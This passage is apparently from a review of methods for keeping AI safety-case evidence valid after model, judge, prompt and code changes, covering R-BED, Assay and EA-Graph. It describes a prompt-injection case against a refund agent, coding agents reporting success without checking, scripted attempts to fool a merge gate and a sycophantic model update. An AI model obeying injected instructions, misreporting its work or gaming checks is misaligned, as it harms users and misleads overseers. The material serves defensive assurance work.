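and returns true if the result is above 0.9. With the values in the paper, the metric is 1 − 8.5/129, or 93.4%. Most of the failures come from a microcontroller, whose error correction catches 99% of memory faults. If a new analysis lowered this to 95%, the metric would be 90.3%, and the check would still pass. At 94% it would be 89.5%, and the check would fail. A version number would flag both edits equally, while the recalculation separates them.

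ACME can also run checks while the vehicle is operating. Every 50 milliseconds, it tests whether the obstacle sensor's readings are within a valid range. A sensor stuck on a value within that range would pass this check. The team used simulated readings because the vehicle was not yet ready for operational trials.

ACME doesn't identify which checks a change affects. The user has to start or schedule an evaluation, which then runs every check it can reach. This is practical when checks take little computation. The largest collection of models from the team's own systems had 5,689 elements and took 4.1 seconds, although an artificially enlarged one ran out of memory. The team plans to add automatic impact analysis linked to version control.

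They also timed three engineers who each developed the same power supply and its safety case. The engineer using ACME took 87 minutes, the one using other modelling tools took 262, and the one working by hand took 505 without attempting the last two steps. Only one engineer used each method, so some of the difference may come from the engineers themselves.

People with expertise still have to write the queries and theorems. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) presents templates meant to reduce this work by turning structured requirements into statements that Isabelle and two model checkers can test.

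### Formulas for a factory vehicle

Engineers can rarely prove that a neural network always detects obstacles. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, by Chih-Hong Cheng and colleagues at Fraunhofer and Siemens, uses metrics and logical formulas instead. Its example is an automated vehicle that moves around a factory and brakes when its camera detects an obstacle. A vehicle that is safe in one factory may not be safe in another with narrower corridors or faster traffic.

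The safety case for this vehicle might state that false detections affect only its performance. If the camera reports an object that isn't there, the vehicle stops for no reason, which wastes time but seems harmless. However, another vehicle could hit it from behind. Cheng and colleagues make the claim precise with a formula, which they describe as heavily simplified:

∀t: d(t) ≥ D ∧ FP(t) ∧ F(t) → ∀t′ ∈ [t, t + T]: d(t′) > 0

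Here d(t) is the distance to the vehicle behind at time t, and D is the longest distance that vehicle needs to brake. FP(t) means the network has made a false detection, and F(t) means the combined sensors also report a nearby object. T is the longest time the front vehicle takes to stop. The formula means that if the vehicle behind has enough distance to brake when a false alarm occurs, the two vehicles will not touch while the front one is braking.

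Each part of the formula has semantic tags, such as "rear-agent" and "braking distance". If the factory buys heavier trucks that need longer to stop, an engineer can search the database for "braking distance" to find this formula among the evidence in the safety case and evaluate it with the new values. The prototype uses red to mark evidence on the GSN tree that has become invalid.

The formula is an if-then statement, so it counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. That part is false if the trucks on the new floor follow too closely. A program that evaluated only this formula would therefore report no problem on the floor where a collision is most likely. The engineer also needs evidence that vehicles on that floor keep their distance.

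Formulas can also show that a change is harmless. Cheng and colleagues consider a camera that processes more images per second. A vehicle moving at 2 metres per second travels 20 centimetres between images at 10 images per second and 10 centimetres at 20, so at the faster rate it detects an obstacle sooner and travels less far before stopping. But the computer then has half as long to process each image, and the formula has no variable for processing time. If the computer can't keep up, the vehicle could become less safe even though the formula still holds.

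Once the engineers know which evidence has failed, they have three possible responses:

- If all the evidence is still valid, they update the values stored in the safety case and close the task.
- If some of it has failed, they try to make it valid again, for example by collecting more data.
- If the structure of the argument no longer fits, people have to revise it. This could happen if the network labelled every pixel in an image instead of detecting objects, because it would make different kinds of mistakes.

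Cheng and colleagues add that, even for the first response, engineers may need to repeat some tests because the argument itself may have gaps. Their short paper demonstrates the idea with a prototype but doesn't measure how well it works.

### When an evaluation gives a different answer each time

Isabelle should give the same verdict each time it checks the same proof, and the theorem defines exactly what the verdict covers. An AI evaluation may give a different result when it is rerun, and there is no equally exact definition of what that result covers.

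*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran coding agents ten times each, with identical settings, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Scores differed from run to run, even at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely next word. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports differences of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between single runs, based on 60,000 attempts at the same benchmark. A power analysis cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36.

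Early cutoff therefore needs a different test for AI evaluations. In the constructed example, goal G5 originally rested on 8 successes in 400 cyberattack tasks, which gave an upper confidence limit of 3.9%. If the developer repeats the evaluation, nearly every transcript will have a new digest, so comparing files will never stop the process. The program could instead check whether the upper limit is still below 5%, which is what matters for G5. With 10 successes it would be, and the goals above G5 would need no attention. But this works only if those goals rely on the 5% threshold alone. The developer would still have to update any risk estimate elsewhere in the safety case that uses the success rate itself, which would have risen from 2% to 2.5%.

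An unchanged score can also hide a change in behaviour. The model might succeed on 8 tasks in both runs but not the same 8, or it might use a more dangerous method the second time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that closely matching scores may show only that the scorer is stable, because a coarse scorer gives very different attempts the same mark. Comparing the results task by task would reveal some of these differences.

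Automatic repetition can also restore a false claim if the system accepts the first pass. Suppose the true success rate is exactly 5%, so G5 is false. The evaluation passes if it produces 11 or fewer successes, which happens by chance in about 1.9% of runs. If the system repeats the evaluation every night and restores G5 after the first pass, it has about a 44% chance of restoring G5 within 30 nights, assuming the runs are independent. Nightly runs would also make the system keep withdrawing G5 when it is true, because some runs fail by chance even when the true rate is only 2%.

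The developer can avoid both errors by choosing the number of runs in advance and counting all of them. Repeating the same 400 tasks three times averages out the model's randomness, but it isn't equivalent to running 1,200 different tasks, because the repeats can't show how the model would do on tasks outside the set.

### The price of a re-run

*EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass over SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars with a frontier model. One pass over a related benchmark that includes images costs more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three models. At $500 a pass, the 9 passes needed to detect a 2-point difference would cost $4,500, and the 36 needed to detect a 1-point difference $18,000. A developer who changes the scaffold several times a day can't repeat every evaluation after each change.

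*EarlyEval* proposes to predict the outcome of an agent's run before the run finishes. The predictions could help a developer decide which full evaluations are urgent. But if the developer used them as evidence, the safety case would also need a claim that the predictions are accurate for the changed model.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) suggests estimating how much effort it would take to regenerate the evidence for each goal that a change has reopened. Engineers use this estimate and the goal's importance for safety to set priorities, then note whether the goal needs a proof, a simulation or a manual review. The process is only partly automated, and a safety case for an AI system would probably need all three kinds of work. An old result may sometimes be usable without a re-run, but the conditions for reusing it depend on how complete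 the record of its inputs is.

### What a passing re-run leaves open

A re-run repeats the old test, which a change to the system may have made less suitable. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists model updates, retraining, new data, scaffold changes and new tools among the changes that can invalidate existing evidence. If the developer gives the model internet access but the 400 tasks run on an isolated machine, the model can't use that access in them, and the evaluation may produce 8 successes again. That result is current and correct, but it doesn't cover the most important thing the model can now do.

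Before restoring G5, someone therefore has to decide whether the tasks still represent the whole class of attacks, whether the scaffold lets the model show its full ability, and whether the judge can recognise the attacks the model now attempts. A system could record these decisions as separate conditions for G5, just as a Datalog rule can require both a tool run and an acceptable result. The evaluation would then run automatically, but the goal would stay suspect until a named person had approved the other conditions.

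The system also has to notice when a test didn't run. Zhang (2026), in *Omission-Safe Conditional Contracts for Evidence-Closed CI Qualification*, studies this problem in continuous integration (CI), the practice of running tests automatically whenever code changes. Suppose a workflow should test a program in two configurations, but the record of one test is missing. A checking program that infers the requirements from the existing records finds one required test and one success, so it accepts the result without detecting that a second test was required.

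An AI developer could make the same mistake with a safety evaluation in three languages. If the job for one language crashes before it writes a log, a script that averages all the logs it finds will report the average for only two languages, and the result won't look wrong.

Zhang compiles the list of required jobs from the workflow's source code and keeps it separate from the results. Some jobs run only under certain conditions, and if the program can't determine whether a condition applied, it withholds approval. Of 31 test cases that should have failed, Zhang's method approved none, while a program that rebuilt the requirements from the surviving records approved 12. Zhang also took a real run with 12 jobs and removed the results of every possible combination of them. The method approved none of the 4,095 incomplete versions.

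ETB's rules offer similar protection, because an engineer lists the required goals before any tool runs. If the result for G12 is missing, ETB can't establish G4. However, neither method shows what happened inside a tool or job that reports success. Zhang notes that a successful job doesn't prove that each test within it ran. An evaluation that skipped half its tasks could therefore still count as complete unless the rule also checks the number of tasks.

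Zhang then tried the method on 240 past runs from six open-source projects. It couldn't approve any of them because the archives didn't show exactly which version of the workflow each run had used.

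## Matching the response to the size of the change

Repeating every evaluation after every edit is impractical, but skipping edits that look small could miss an important one. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes scaling the response to how strongly the evidence relies on the changed component and how large the change is. R-BED (Risk-Based Evaluability Design) is a specification for deciding whether an AI system may operate. It covers the system as configured, including its model, prompts, tools and permissions. Its Evidence Validity Register tracks how long people can rely on each item of evidence.

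### What a record in the register holds

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The claim that the evidence supports |
| Test pointers | Where to find the tests and their traces |
| Configuration pins | The model, prompts, tools, permissions, retrieval sources, memory, workflow, data, controls and monitoring in place during the test |
| Operating conditions | The conditions the test covered |
| Timestamp, owner and uncertainty | When the evidence dates from, who is responsible for it and how uncertain it is |
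| Review-by date | When somebody must look at the evidence again |
| Hard expiry (optional) | When the evidence stops counting |
| Triggers | Events that invalidate the evidence (required if the claim concerns severe or irreversible harm) |
| Reassessment | What to do after a trigger |
| Authorisation dependency | Whether permission to operate the system rests on this evidence |
| Declared dependencies | The components the evidence relies on, each marked critical, relevant or peripheral |

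The configuration pins describe the system under test, although they resemble an input manifest. Srivastava's list of component kinds does not include judge models, rubrics or task sets, so a developer would have to add these before using the register for AI evaluations.

Each claim has one of four statuses: supported within stated bounds, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. "Unresolved" means the evidence is inadequate, so it is the closest fit for a suspect claim. After the review-by date, a claim can stay supported until a stated retest deadline, but it can't justify giving the system more authority. After the hard expiry, the claim becomes unresolved.

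If a declared dependency changes before either date, somebody has to reassess the evidence early. Checking only the validity window would miss such a change. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) also uses both conditions, with a maximum age for the evidence behind each control.

### Two judgments and four responses

When a component changes, somebody labels the change a patch, a minor change or a major one. The register then looks up the response:

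| Declared dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"No effect" means the team only records the change. In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can't support new decisions until somebody repeats the test, but it can support an existing authorisation until a deadline. Invalid evidence no longer supports the claim. Srivastava offers these entries as illustrative defaults, which organisations may make stricter.

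In the constructed example, a new judge raised the count of successful cyberattacks from 8 to 17, too many for goal G5 to hold. If the developer had declared the judge a critical dependency and called its replacement a major change, the evidence would have become invalid and G5 would have lost its support at once. If the developer had called the replacement minor, G5 would have kept its support until the retest deadline.

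If the developer had also declared the judge merely relevant, the table would require only a review. The reviewer might well confirm the old result, because they could not tell from it that a new judge would count twice as many successes. If the judge were declared peripheral, nobody would review the result.

### The six rules

Srivastava adds six rules for using the register:

- E1: Only declared dependencies count. If a record declares none, any change larger than a patch makes a retest necessary.
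- E2: A claim becomes unresolved when its evidence is invalid. If the evidence needs a retest, the claim stays supported until the deadline but can't justify more authority for the system.
- E3: If an authorisation rests on evidence that needs a retest or has become invalid, whoever is responsible for the authorisation must review it.
- E4: An authorisation can't outlast the hard expiry of any evidence it depends on.
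- E5: A supported claim about severe or irreversible harm needs at least one record in the register, and expired evidence can't support any claim.
- E6: The register does not model the build-up of many small changes, so organisations should set their own limit.

E1 protects against an empty list of dependencies but not against an incomplete one. If the record for G5's evidence declares no dependencies, a new judge forces a retest if the change is larger than a patch. If the record declares the model but omits the judge, a new judge has no effect, so adding one correct entry has removed the protection. Srivastava calls an undeclared dependency a defect of the record, but the table can't reveal it. A program could find some of these defects by listing every component that appears in the pins but not among the dependencies, and prompting the owner to explain each omission.

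E6 leaves a larger gap. Suppose the system prompt is a relevant dependency and the team edits it 40 times, calling each edit a patch. The register reports "no effect" 40 times, even if little of the original prompt remains. If the team had made the same edits all at once and called them a major change, the table would have required a retest. A team can split up a large change this way without intending to avoid the tests.

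Small changes can also interact. On 16 April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic changed the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, by adding an instruction to be less verbose. According to LeadDev, the instruction limited responses between tool calls to 25 words. Combined with other prompt changes, it made the agent's coding worse, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

As a safeguard, the team could measure every change against the version pinned in the evidence rather than the previous version. The fortieth edit would then count as a large change, because the prompt would differ greatly from the tested one. This wouldn't detect small changes to several components that matter only together, so the team would still need to limit the total number of changes between tests.

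### The refund agent

Srivastava demonstrates the register on a customer-service agent that answers questions about policy and can start refunds. An attacker might hide an instruction in a note that the agent retrieves. The agent then requests a refund above the permitted limit, although its written reply to the customer looks normal. In the first tests, 3 of 20 such notes lead to an over-limit request.

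The claim CL-02 is that a check on the server rejects over-limit refunds whatever the model produces. Before testing, the team sets a threshold: the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate must be at most 10%. Testers then force 25 over-limit requests, and none of the refunds goes through. With no failures in n tests, the exact interval has the upper limit

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

With no failures in 25 tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 13.7%, so CL-02 stays unresolved. Nobody has tested how quickly the team would detect a failure either. The developer next adds an independent authorisation service, and reviewers from outside the team that built the agent force 60 requests, none of which goes through. The upper limit falls to 6.0%, and CL-02 becomes supported, but only for this build, payment gateway and period.

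The paper also gives 29 as the number of clean tests needed for a 10% threshold. That figure uses a one-sided limit, with 0.05 in the formula instead of 0.025. With the two-sided limit from the refund example, the team would need 36. A team with 30 clean tests could call the claim supported or unresolved depending on the limit, so it should state which limit applies when it sets the threshold. Either way, 10% suits only a small pilot in which people still approve refunds. By the one-sided formula, a 1% threshold would take 299 clean tests and a 0.1% threshold would take 2,995.

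The agent may then handle 5% of tickets for 30 days. It can't go into general use, because no evidence from real operation supports another claim, that no unauthorised refund is ever completed. Srivastava traces four possible changes to the records behind this pilot. The cross-account test in the table consists of 60 forced attempts to see another customer's data, none of which succeeds.

| Change | Over-limit test | Monitoring drill | Cross-account test | Detection-speed drill |
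|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch to the system prompt | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Minor change to the control on account data | No effect | No effect | Retest | No effect |
| Minor model update | Retest | No effect | Review | No effect |
| Major model update | Invalid | Review | Retest | No effect |

After a major model update, CL-02 returns to unresolved, and somebody must review the permission to run the pilot. In this example, the permission itself is stricter and lapses after any change of model version. The table therefore determines which tests to repeat, but whether the pilot can continue depends on the terms of the permission.

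The example also shows how uncertain the dependency levels are. Both the over-limit test and the cross-account test force 60 attempts against a server control that does not rely on the model. Yet the model is a critical dependency for the over-limit test and only a relevant one for the cross-account test. One might expect the cross-account test to have the stricter level, since it concerns the more serious harm: nobody can undo a disclosure of private data. Srivastava chose the levels afterwards to reproduce a table in a companion specification, so the example can show how the table works but not how to choose the levels.

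Srivastava invented all the data, and nobody has tested whether the method improves decisions. A script recalculates the example, but the public R-BED software does not include the register. The paper lists seven hypotheses for future studies, including one about whether teams can keep the records at an acceptable cost. None addresses whether reviewers would agree on how critical a dependency is, or whether the table selects the right evidence. Other research offers little help so far. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, reviewed 262 papers on validating AI agents and found that only 14 were mainly about whether results stay valid over time.

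### When nobody knows the full list of dependencies

Koch's *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) is more cautious about incomplete lists. It presents the Agile-V Assurance Spine, a set of rules for deciding when evidence justifies a step such as merging code, releasing firmware or ordering circuit boards. Each item of evidence comes with a list of "invalidators", things that would undermine it if they changed. These may be source code, requirements, policies, environments, tools, models, datasets, hardware or a person's authority.

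After a change, an assessment of the evidence has one of four outcomes: unchanged, revalidation required, stale or unknown. The team may reuse the evidence only if its listed dependencies are unchanged and the list is known to be complete, because an unlisted dependency may have changed. The team must repeat more of the checks in higher-risk work.

This rule would protect G5 in the case that E1 misses, where the record declares the model but not the judge. The developer would have to establish that the list was complete before reusing the old result. But a person who forgot the judge may also believe that the list is complete, so the rule helps most when people know they are unsure.

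Koch illustrates the rules with a temperature sensor in an electronic product. When engineers revise the circuit board and the sensor's interrupt signal moves to another pin, they have to repeat the checks of the firmware's pin assignments and the tests on real hardware. The software interface hasn't changed, so the evidence for it may still count, and so may the approval of the original requirement.

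Moving one pin is a small edit, but firmware that still expects the signal on the old pin would not receive it. Koch's rules identify the affected tests because those tests depend on the pin, so nobody has to classify the change as major. But the rules provide no low-effort way to handle a harmless edit unless somebody assesses it and finds the evidence unaffected.

Koch's rules exist as software with tests for prepared scenarios. The tests show that a program can apply the rules consistently, but not that the rules work inside a commercial coding agent or reduce defects. Koch proposes a benchmark that would include cases where an incomplete list passes as unchanged and measure how precisely the rules select the evidence to recheck.

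### Small edits with large effects

R-BED's table works only if the labels predict what a change does to the evidence. Version numbers are a poor guide to the effects of a model update. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of several open-weight models. Three updates that they class as minor raised average accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, while the generational update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised it by only 4. The updates also broke correct answers. On one set of programming problems, the old models had between 43 and 125 correct solutions, and each of five updates broke 10 to 17 of them.

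Sheng and Lu also looked for a signal that would predict which answers an update breaks. They tried the new model's confidence and several measures of how far its outputs had moved from the old model's. No signal worked best for every task and update.

A study of judge models gives some support to labelling updates by size. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) updated judges that graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, while keeping their prompts fixed. The researchers counted the grades that matched a human's before the update but not after it.

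| Update | Grades lost, simple prompt | Grades lost, rubric of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 4.8% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 28.0% | 11.5% |

With the simple prompt, the small step from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash lost only 2.3%. Yu and colleagues describe these figures as shares of the old judge's correct grades, but they must be shares of all grades. GPT-4o Mini was right about 58% of the time with the simple prompt, so losing 28% of its correct grades would lower accuracy by at most 16 points. Accuracy actually fell by about 21 points.

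The rubric more than doubled the losses from the Gemini update and more than halved those from the GPT update. The same update can therefore be large for one evaluation and moderate for another, so a single label for each update is not enough. Even the smallest loss, 2.3%, could matter for G5. It amounts to about 9 of 400 verdicts, and four extra successes were enough to push the upper limit above 5%. Verdicts on cyberattacks may be more stable than relevance grades, but the developer would have to test that.

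Prompt edits are even harder to label. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts for one judge model, all with the same definition of harm. The judge then graded the responses of six models to 400 harmful requests. For one model, DeepSeek V3, the share of responses graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. Rewording the prompt without changing the judge's role or method shifted that share by up to 20.1 percentage points.

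Most engineers would class a rewording as a patch, which would need at most a review under R-BED's table. The effect also varied by subject, from 39.6 points for copyright to 3.5 for cybercrime and none for harassment. On G5's 400 tasks, a shift of 3.5 points would be 14 successes. The experiment had no human grades for comparison, so it can't show which wording was most accurate.

An agent's own system prompt can matter as much. *Mind the GAP* (2026) measured how often agents' tool calls were safe under prompts that stressed safety, stayed neutral or encouraged tool use. The share of safe calls varied by 21 percentage points for Claude and by 57 for GPT-5.2. The prompts were deliberately different, so the result is weak evidence about small edits. But it suggests that the prompt is a more critical dependency for some models than for others, so the level declared for the prompt may also be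 wrong after a developer replaces the model.

Sometimes there is no visible change to label. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, point out that companies can update hosted models without changing the version name. In their small trial, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspect a silent update but acknowledge that ordinary randomness can produce such differences. They propose that the company using the model set a threshold for each type of risk, test repeatedly, and review any result that misses it. They chose the thresholds in their own trial by intuition and leave open how to choose better ones.

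### Measuring the size of a change

Before the first release, a developer could replace some of these guesses with measurements by altering each input and recording how much the result changes. For G5, any input whose routine edits can add four successes should be classed as a critical dependency. An input that never shifts the count by more than one could be classed as peripheral, at least until the model changes.

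After a real change, the developer could run a small trial to decide between a review and a full retest. Such trials easily miss rare effects. If a change affects 2% of tasks, a random sample of 50 has about a 36% chance of containing none of them.

A trial also covers only the behaviour its tasks were designed to measure. In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic (too eager to agree with users). The update's offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the few users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Anyone running a trial based on the same evaluations would probably have labelled the update harmless.

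### Who decides after a flag

R-BED's register shows when a decision is needed, and people make the decision. The person responsible for the authorisation can let the system operate, restrict it, refer the decision upwards, have the problem fixed, or stop the system. If a claim concerns severe or irreversible harm, this person can't also be the owner of the evaluation or of the business that uses the system.

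The labels need similar protection, because a change labelled "no effect" never reaches that person. The engineer who made the change understands it best but may want to avoid the delay of a retest. Koch distinguishes five levels of independence, from an agent checking its own work to a review by a separate organisation. The upper levels require somebody who cannot alter the work or the criteria, and giving a second AI model a different prompt is not enough to reach them.

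Koch freezes the criteria once verification begins, so a team can't relax them after a failure. The same principle, applied to the register, would stop a developer from downgrading the judge to a peripheral dependency just before replacing it. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* requires any rule for ignoring harmless changes, such as new formatting in a settings file, to be written into the policy, where reviewers can examine it.

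For medical devices, an outside body can check such judgments in advance. Mirto and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration has issued final guidance on "predetermined change control plans" for devices that use AI. The manufacturer's plan describes the changes it expects to make and how it will validate them, and the regulator reviews the plan before the manufacturer makes those changes.

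A release may be due before the retest is finished. Koch allows an authorised person to waive a requirement for a limited purpose and time, but the record must read "waived", not "pass". Postponing the decision does not authorise the release. If the developer had to release its model before the new judge had graded all 400 transcripts, the safety case would show G5 as unresolved, with the name of the person who accepted the risk and the date the waiver ends.

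## Binding claims to content fingerprints

R-BED's register relies on people to label each change as patch, minor or major. With digests, software can at least detect that an input has changed, whatever its label. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) describes a tool that does this for claims about code. The tool is for teams that use AI coding agents, which sometimes report success without having checked.

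An Assay claim might be that the tests pass for one module, meaning one directory of code. The tool stores the command that ran, its exit code (which shows whether the command succeeded), a digest of the output and the number of tests. This claim is about as specific as a low-level goal in GSN, but Assay has no argument connecting it to a higher-level goal.

The main design decision is what the digest should cover. A digest of only the module's own files misses changes in other code that the module uses, while a digest of the whole repository changes with every edit and so puts every claim in doubt.

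### The dependency cone and its hash

Assay's digest covers the module's dependency cone, which consists of the module and everything it depends on, directly or through other modules. One module depends on another if any of its files imports a file from the other. The cone is the same idea as the closure of an input manifest, except that it includes the item itself.

The five-module example below adapts one by Tiwari and colleagues. It keeps their modules core, app and util and adds two invented modules and a set of links.

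| Module | Imports | Dependency cone | Claim after an edit to core |
|---|---|---|---|
| app | api | app, api, core, util | Stale |
| api | core | api, core, util | Stale |
| core | util | core, util | Stale |
| cli | util | cli, util | Fresh |
| util | nothing | util | Fresh |

Let h(m) be the digest of module m's own files. The cone hash ĥ(m) is a digest of h(m) together with the cone hashes of the modules that m imports:

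```
ĥ(util) = H( h(util) )
ĥ(core) = H( h(core), ĥ(util) )
ĥ(api)  = H( h(api),  ĥ(core) )
ĥ(app)  = H( h(app),  ĥ(api) )
ĥ(cli)  = H( h(cli),  ĥ(util) )
```

H is the digest function. An edit to core changes h(core), which changes the cone hash ĥ(core), then ĥ(api), then ĥ(app). The cone hashes of util and cli stay the same. If modules import each other in a loop, Assay gives the whole loop one shared cone hash.

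When someone records a claim, Assay stores the module's current cone hash with it. The claim is stale if the module's cone hash later differs from the stored one. (In the terms used so far, its evidence is stale and the claim is suspect.) If the engineer undoes the edit to core, the old cone hashes return and the three claims are fresh again. With a version number that only increases, they would have stayed flagged.

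### Why the flags are sound and minimal

Tiwari and colleagues prove two properties of this method. The first is soundness, which means that if any module in a claim's cone changes, the claim becomes stale. The edited module gets a new digest, which changes the cone hash of every module that imports it, and so on up to the module the claim is about. Adding an import also makes the claim stale, because it requires editing a file in the cone.

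It is also minimal, meaning that a claim stays fresh if nothing in its cone changes. The imports are written in the files, so unchanged files mean an unchanged cone, and the same calculation on the same content gives the same hash. Both results assume that different contents never produce the same hash, which is safe to assume with a modern hash function.

Together, the two results mean that editing a module makes a claim stale if and only if the claim is about that module or one that depends on it. A developer can therefore list the affected claims before making the edit.

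"Minimal" refers to content, not behaviour. If an engineer fixes a typo in a comment in core, three claims become stale even though the program behaves the same. Assay compares source files, so it has no equivalent of the early cutoff in build systems.

Soundness also covers only what is in the cone. Code doesn't normally import its own tests, so if the tests for app are in a separate directory, they are outside app's cone. By these definitions, somebody could rewrite all of those tests and the claim that app passes its tests would stay fresh. An Assay claim can cover several modules, so a team could close this gap by adding the test directory to the claim.

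### Three ways to bind a claim

Tiwari and colleagues measured how much re-checking each choice of digest would cause in five public repositories. They gave each module one claim, then drew random sets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 modules to edit, with 100 draws for each size. A digest of the whole repository flagged every claim in every draw. The table shows the results for the other two choices with four edited modules.

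| Repository | Modules | Flagged: module's own digest | Flagged: cone hash | Necessary flags missed by own digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastAPI | 195 | 2.1% | 7.9% | 22.7% |
| Express | 35 | 11.4% | 16.6% | 27.8% |
| Axum | 90 | 4.4% | 66.3% | 67.6% |
| Flask | 16 | 25.0% | 66.7% | 45.7% |
| Gin | 7 | 57.1% | 81.9% | 29.3% |

The cone hash was guaranteed to miss no necessary flags in this experiment because Tiwari and colleagues defined those flags using the same import graph from which they computed the hashes. The experiment therefore measures how much work each method causes, but does not show how many real dependencies are missing from the import graph.

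The last column seems to average the share of flags missed in each draw, which makes the module's own digest look better than it is. In FastAPI, the digest flags 2.1% of claims when 7.9% need a flag, so across all draws it misses nearly three quarters of the claims it should flag. In Axum, it misses about 93%. Most FastAPI draws produce few or no missed flags, but a draw that includes a widely used package produces a great many.

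The repositories' figures differ partly because of size. Four modules are 57% of Gin but only 2% of FastAPI, so Gin's figure would be high even if its modules were unconnected. The other reason is the shape of the import graph. Most of FastAPI's modules are documentation examples that import one central package and are not imported by any other module, so a random edit usually affects only the claim about the edited example.

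Tiwari and colleagues' data suggest that Axum's 66.3% comes from edits to a minority of widely used modules, rather than from the deep chain of modules that they say most edits fall into. The median edit in Axum reaches only the edited module, but 24 of the 90 modules need the strictest level of review, apparently because most of the repository depends on them. Four random edits would hit at least one of the 24 about 72% of the time. If each hit made about 91% of the claims stale, the average would be close to the measured 66.3%.

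Real edits aren't random, either. FastAPI's central package had 38 commits in 90 days, more than any other module, and an edit to it reaches 177 of the 195 modules. In everyday use, the cone hash would probably flag far more than 7.9% of FastAPI's claims. The same would likely happen to an AI developer if most of its evaluations share a scaffold that engineers edit every day.

### Twelve scripted attempts to pass the gate

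Assay also includes a gate, which decides without using an AI model whether a change may be merged into the main code. It determines which claims the change needs, and requires more of them when the change has wider effects or touches riskier code. Each required claim must be fresh, signed, plausible and accepted by somebody other than its author.

Tiwari and colleagues tested it on a twelve-file Python project with scripts that played an honest or dishonest developer and a reviewer.

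| Scripted behaviour | Gate | Check that blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest edit with limited reach, tests run, independent reviewer accepts | Pass | |
| Honest edit to a central module, with extra checks and human sign-off | Pass | |
| Dispute lasts three rounds and a human resolves it | Pass | |
| No evidence | Fail | Coverage |
| Evidence for the edited module but not for those that depend on it | Fail | Coverage |
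| Evidence from before the edit | Fail | Freshness |
| Developer approves their own claim | Fail | Separation of duties |
| Forged claim and approval | Fail | Signature |
| Broken code, real test run | Fail | Exit code |
| Broken code, fake test command | Fail | Plausibility |
| Broken code, failing test deleted | Fail | Number of tests |
| Reviewer refutes the claim | Fail | Review |

The outcome of only one of the nine dishonest or inadequate attempts depended on the digest. In the deleted-test case, the developer reran the tests after the edit, so the evidence was fresh, and a careless reviewer accepted it. The gate still blocked the change because fewer tests had run than before.

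The designers of the checks also wrote the attacks, and they recommend testing by independent attackers. An attacker could, for example, replace each deleted test with an empty one to keep the count the same. Tiwari and colleagues plan to record the identity of each test, which would expose the substitution. An AI developer could similarly swap 20 hard tasks for 20 easy ones in a set of 400 without changing the total.

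### Strength and freshness as separate marks

Assay ties claims to whole directories, which can be too coarse. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) ties them to smaller pieces of content, such as a single table entry. The system is a memory for coding agents that return to a project after code or data it relies on has changed.

In an example from Hsu and colleagues, a file contains a table of rates. One claim, about the price for ordinary customers, depends on the entry "base", which is 0.10. Another, about VIP customers, depends on "vip", which is 0.80. In a new version of the file, "base" is unchanged and the new value of "vip" is withheld. Checking a digest of the whole file would put both claims in doubt, but EA-Graph flags only the VIP claim. In their generated test projects, checking by file flagged about 88 of 96 behaviours when only about 17 needed flagging.

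EA-Graph gives each stored fact two independent marks. The evidence grade records how good the grounds are:

- "proven" if software extracted the fact by fixed rules or somebody verified it by observation;
- "partial" if the grounds are incomplete, or if a language model proposed the fact;
- "unknown" if nothing yet shows that two connected-looking things are the same.

The freshness mark is "fresh" if the content still has the digest it had when the fact was recorded, and "stale" otherwise. An answer based on several facts takes the lowest grade among them. If any fact is stale, EA-Graph withholds the answer, however high its grade, and lists what somebody must re-establish.

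A single confidence score would not show whether a result is weak because its judge is outdated or because its sample is small. In the constructed example, goal G5 concerns the success rate on cyberattack tasks. A result from 400 tasks graded by an old judge might get the same score as one from 20 tasks graded by the current judge, but the developer would need to regrade the 400 transcripts in the first case and run more tasks in the second.

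Nobody can check the VIP claim against the new value, so EA-Graph labels it "unprovable". The program keeps the old rate of 0.80, because losing the proof doesn't show that the working code is wrong. An AI developer could face the same problem if a supplier replaced a judge model and withdrew access to the old one before anybody had compared the two.

Hsu and colleagues tested the system in 42 sessions with two Claude models, on seven generated projects. In each session, the model had EA-Graph's records, prose notes or no notes, and had to find the claims that no longer held or that nobody could check. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of affected claims found. A perfect answer scores 1.

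| Model | EA-Graph, median F1 | Prose notes | No notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.270 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 1.000 |

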